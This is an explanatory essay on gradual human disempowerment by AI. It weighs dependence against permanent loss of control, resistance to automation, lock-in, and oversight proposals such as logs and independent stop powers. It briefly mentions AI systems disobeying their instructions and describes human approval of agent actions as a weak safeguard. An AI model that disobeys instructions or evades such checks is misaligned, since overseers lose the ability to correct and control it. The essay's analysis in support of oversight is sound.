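
The process could begin before AI systems work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people working with AI may outcompete people working without it, even if their output reflects human values less well.

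People can depend on AI without permanently losing control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. The tour company without clerks depends on its AI agent, but it could still hire and train people.

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. People often resist technology that threatens their jobs, as English textile workers did when they broke machines in 1811 and 1812. Many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise. Countries with different laws and institutions will also adopt AI at different speeds, which makes a single worldwide slide less likely.

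This is a good reason to doubt the process would be smooth, but resistance doesn't always reverse a change. Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of the machine-breaking was often short-lived, and thinks people whose livelihoods depend on AI could form a powerful bloc to defend it. Strikes also work best while employers still need the strikers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about why institutions serve people, resistance would have to come fairly early to succeed.

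### Which changes would be improvements?

A practice with lasting effects could make things worse. If a government could read every company's AI logs, it might catch a company using AI to gain power, or it might use the logs to watch its opponents. Researchers have tested few forecasts even 20 or 30 years ahead, and Thorstad argues that when evidence about the distant future is this thin, the possible good and bad effects largely cancel.

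Suppose a rule on log access had a 60% chance of helping and a 40% chance of doing equal harm. Its expected benefit would be a fifth as large as if it were certain to help. The 1 in 200 chance in the table would then be worth about as much as a 1 in 1,000 chance of a definite improvement.

Thorstad thinks some long-term effects don't cancel out. His example is the Space Guard Survey, a set of American projects that has mapped about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across for $70 million. Knowing where a dangerous asteroid is seems much more likely to help than to harm. A log that shows investigators when an AI system has disobeyed its instructions similarly warns of a danger and leaves people free to decide what to do.

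Well-meant rules can also entrench mistakes. The testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands. In early 2025, before that experiment, a law requiring a person to approve every action by an AI agent might have looked prudent, but it would have made a weak safeguard compulsory and might have discouraged companies from developing a better one.

MacAskill calls a version of this problem the "lock-in paradox". He argues that some institutions may have to be locked in to prevent a worse and more complete lock-in later. Hanson replies that a central power strong enough to limit competition between values could itself cause the lock-in that MacAskill fears.

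*AGI and Lock-in* suggests a compromise, in which an institution resists all changes except those made in ways people have endorsed, such as by democratic vote. For AI, that would favour protecting people's ability to change course over making a particular method permanent. For example, a law could require that someone independent can always read an advanced system's records and stop the system, but leave the technical details open. That person would hold a great deal of power, so the law would also need to specify who appoints them and who can remove them.
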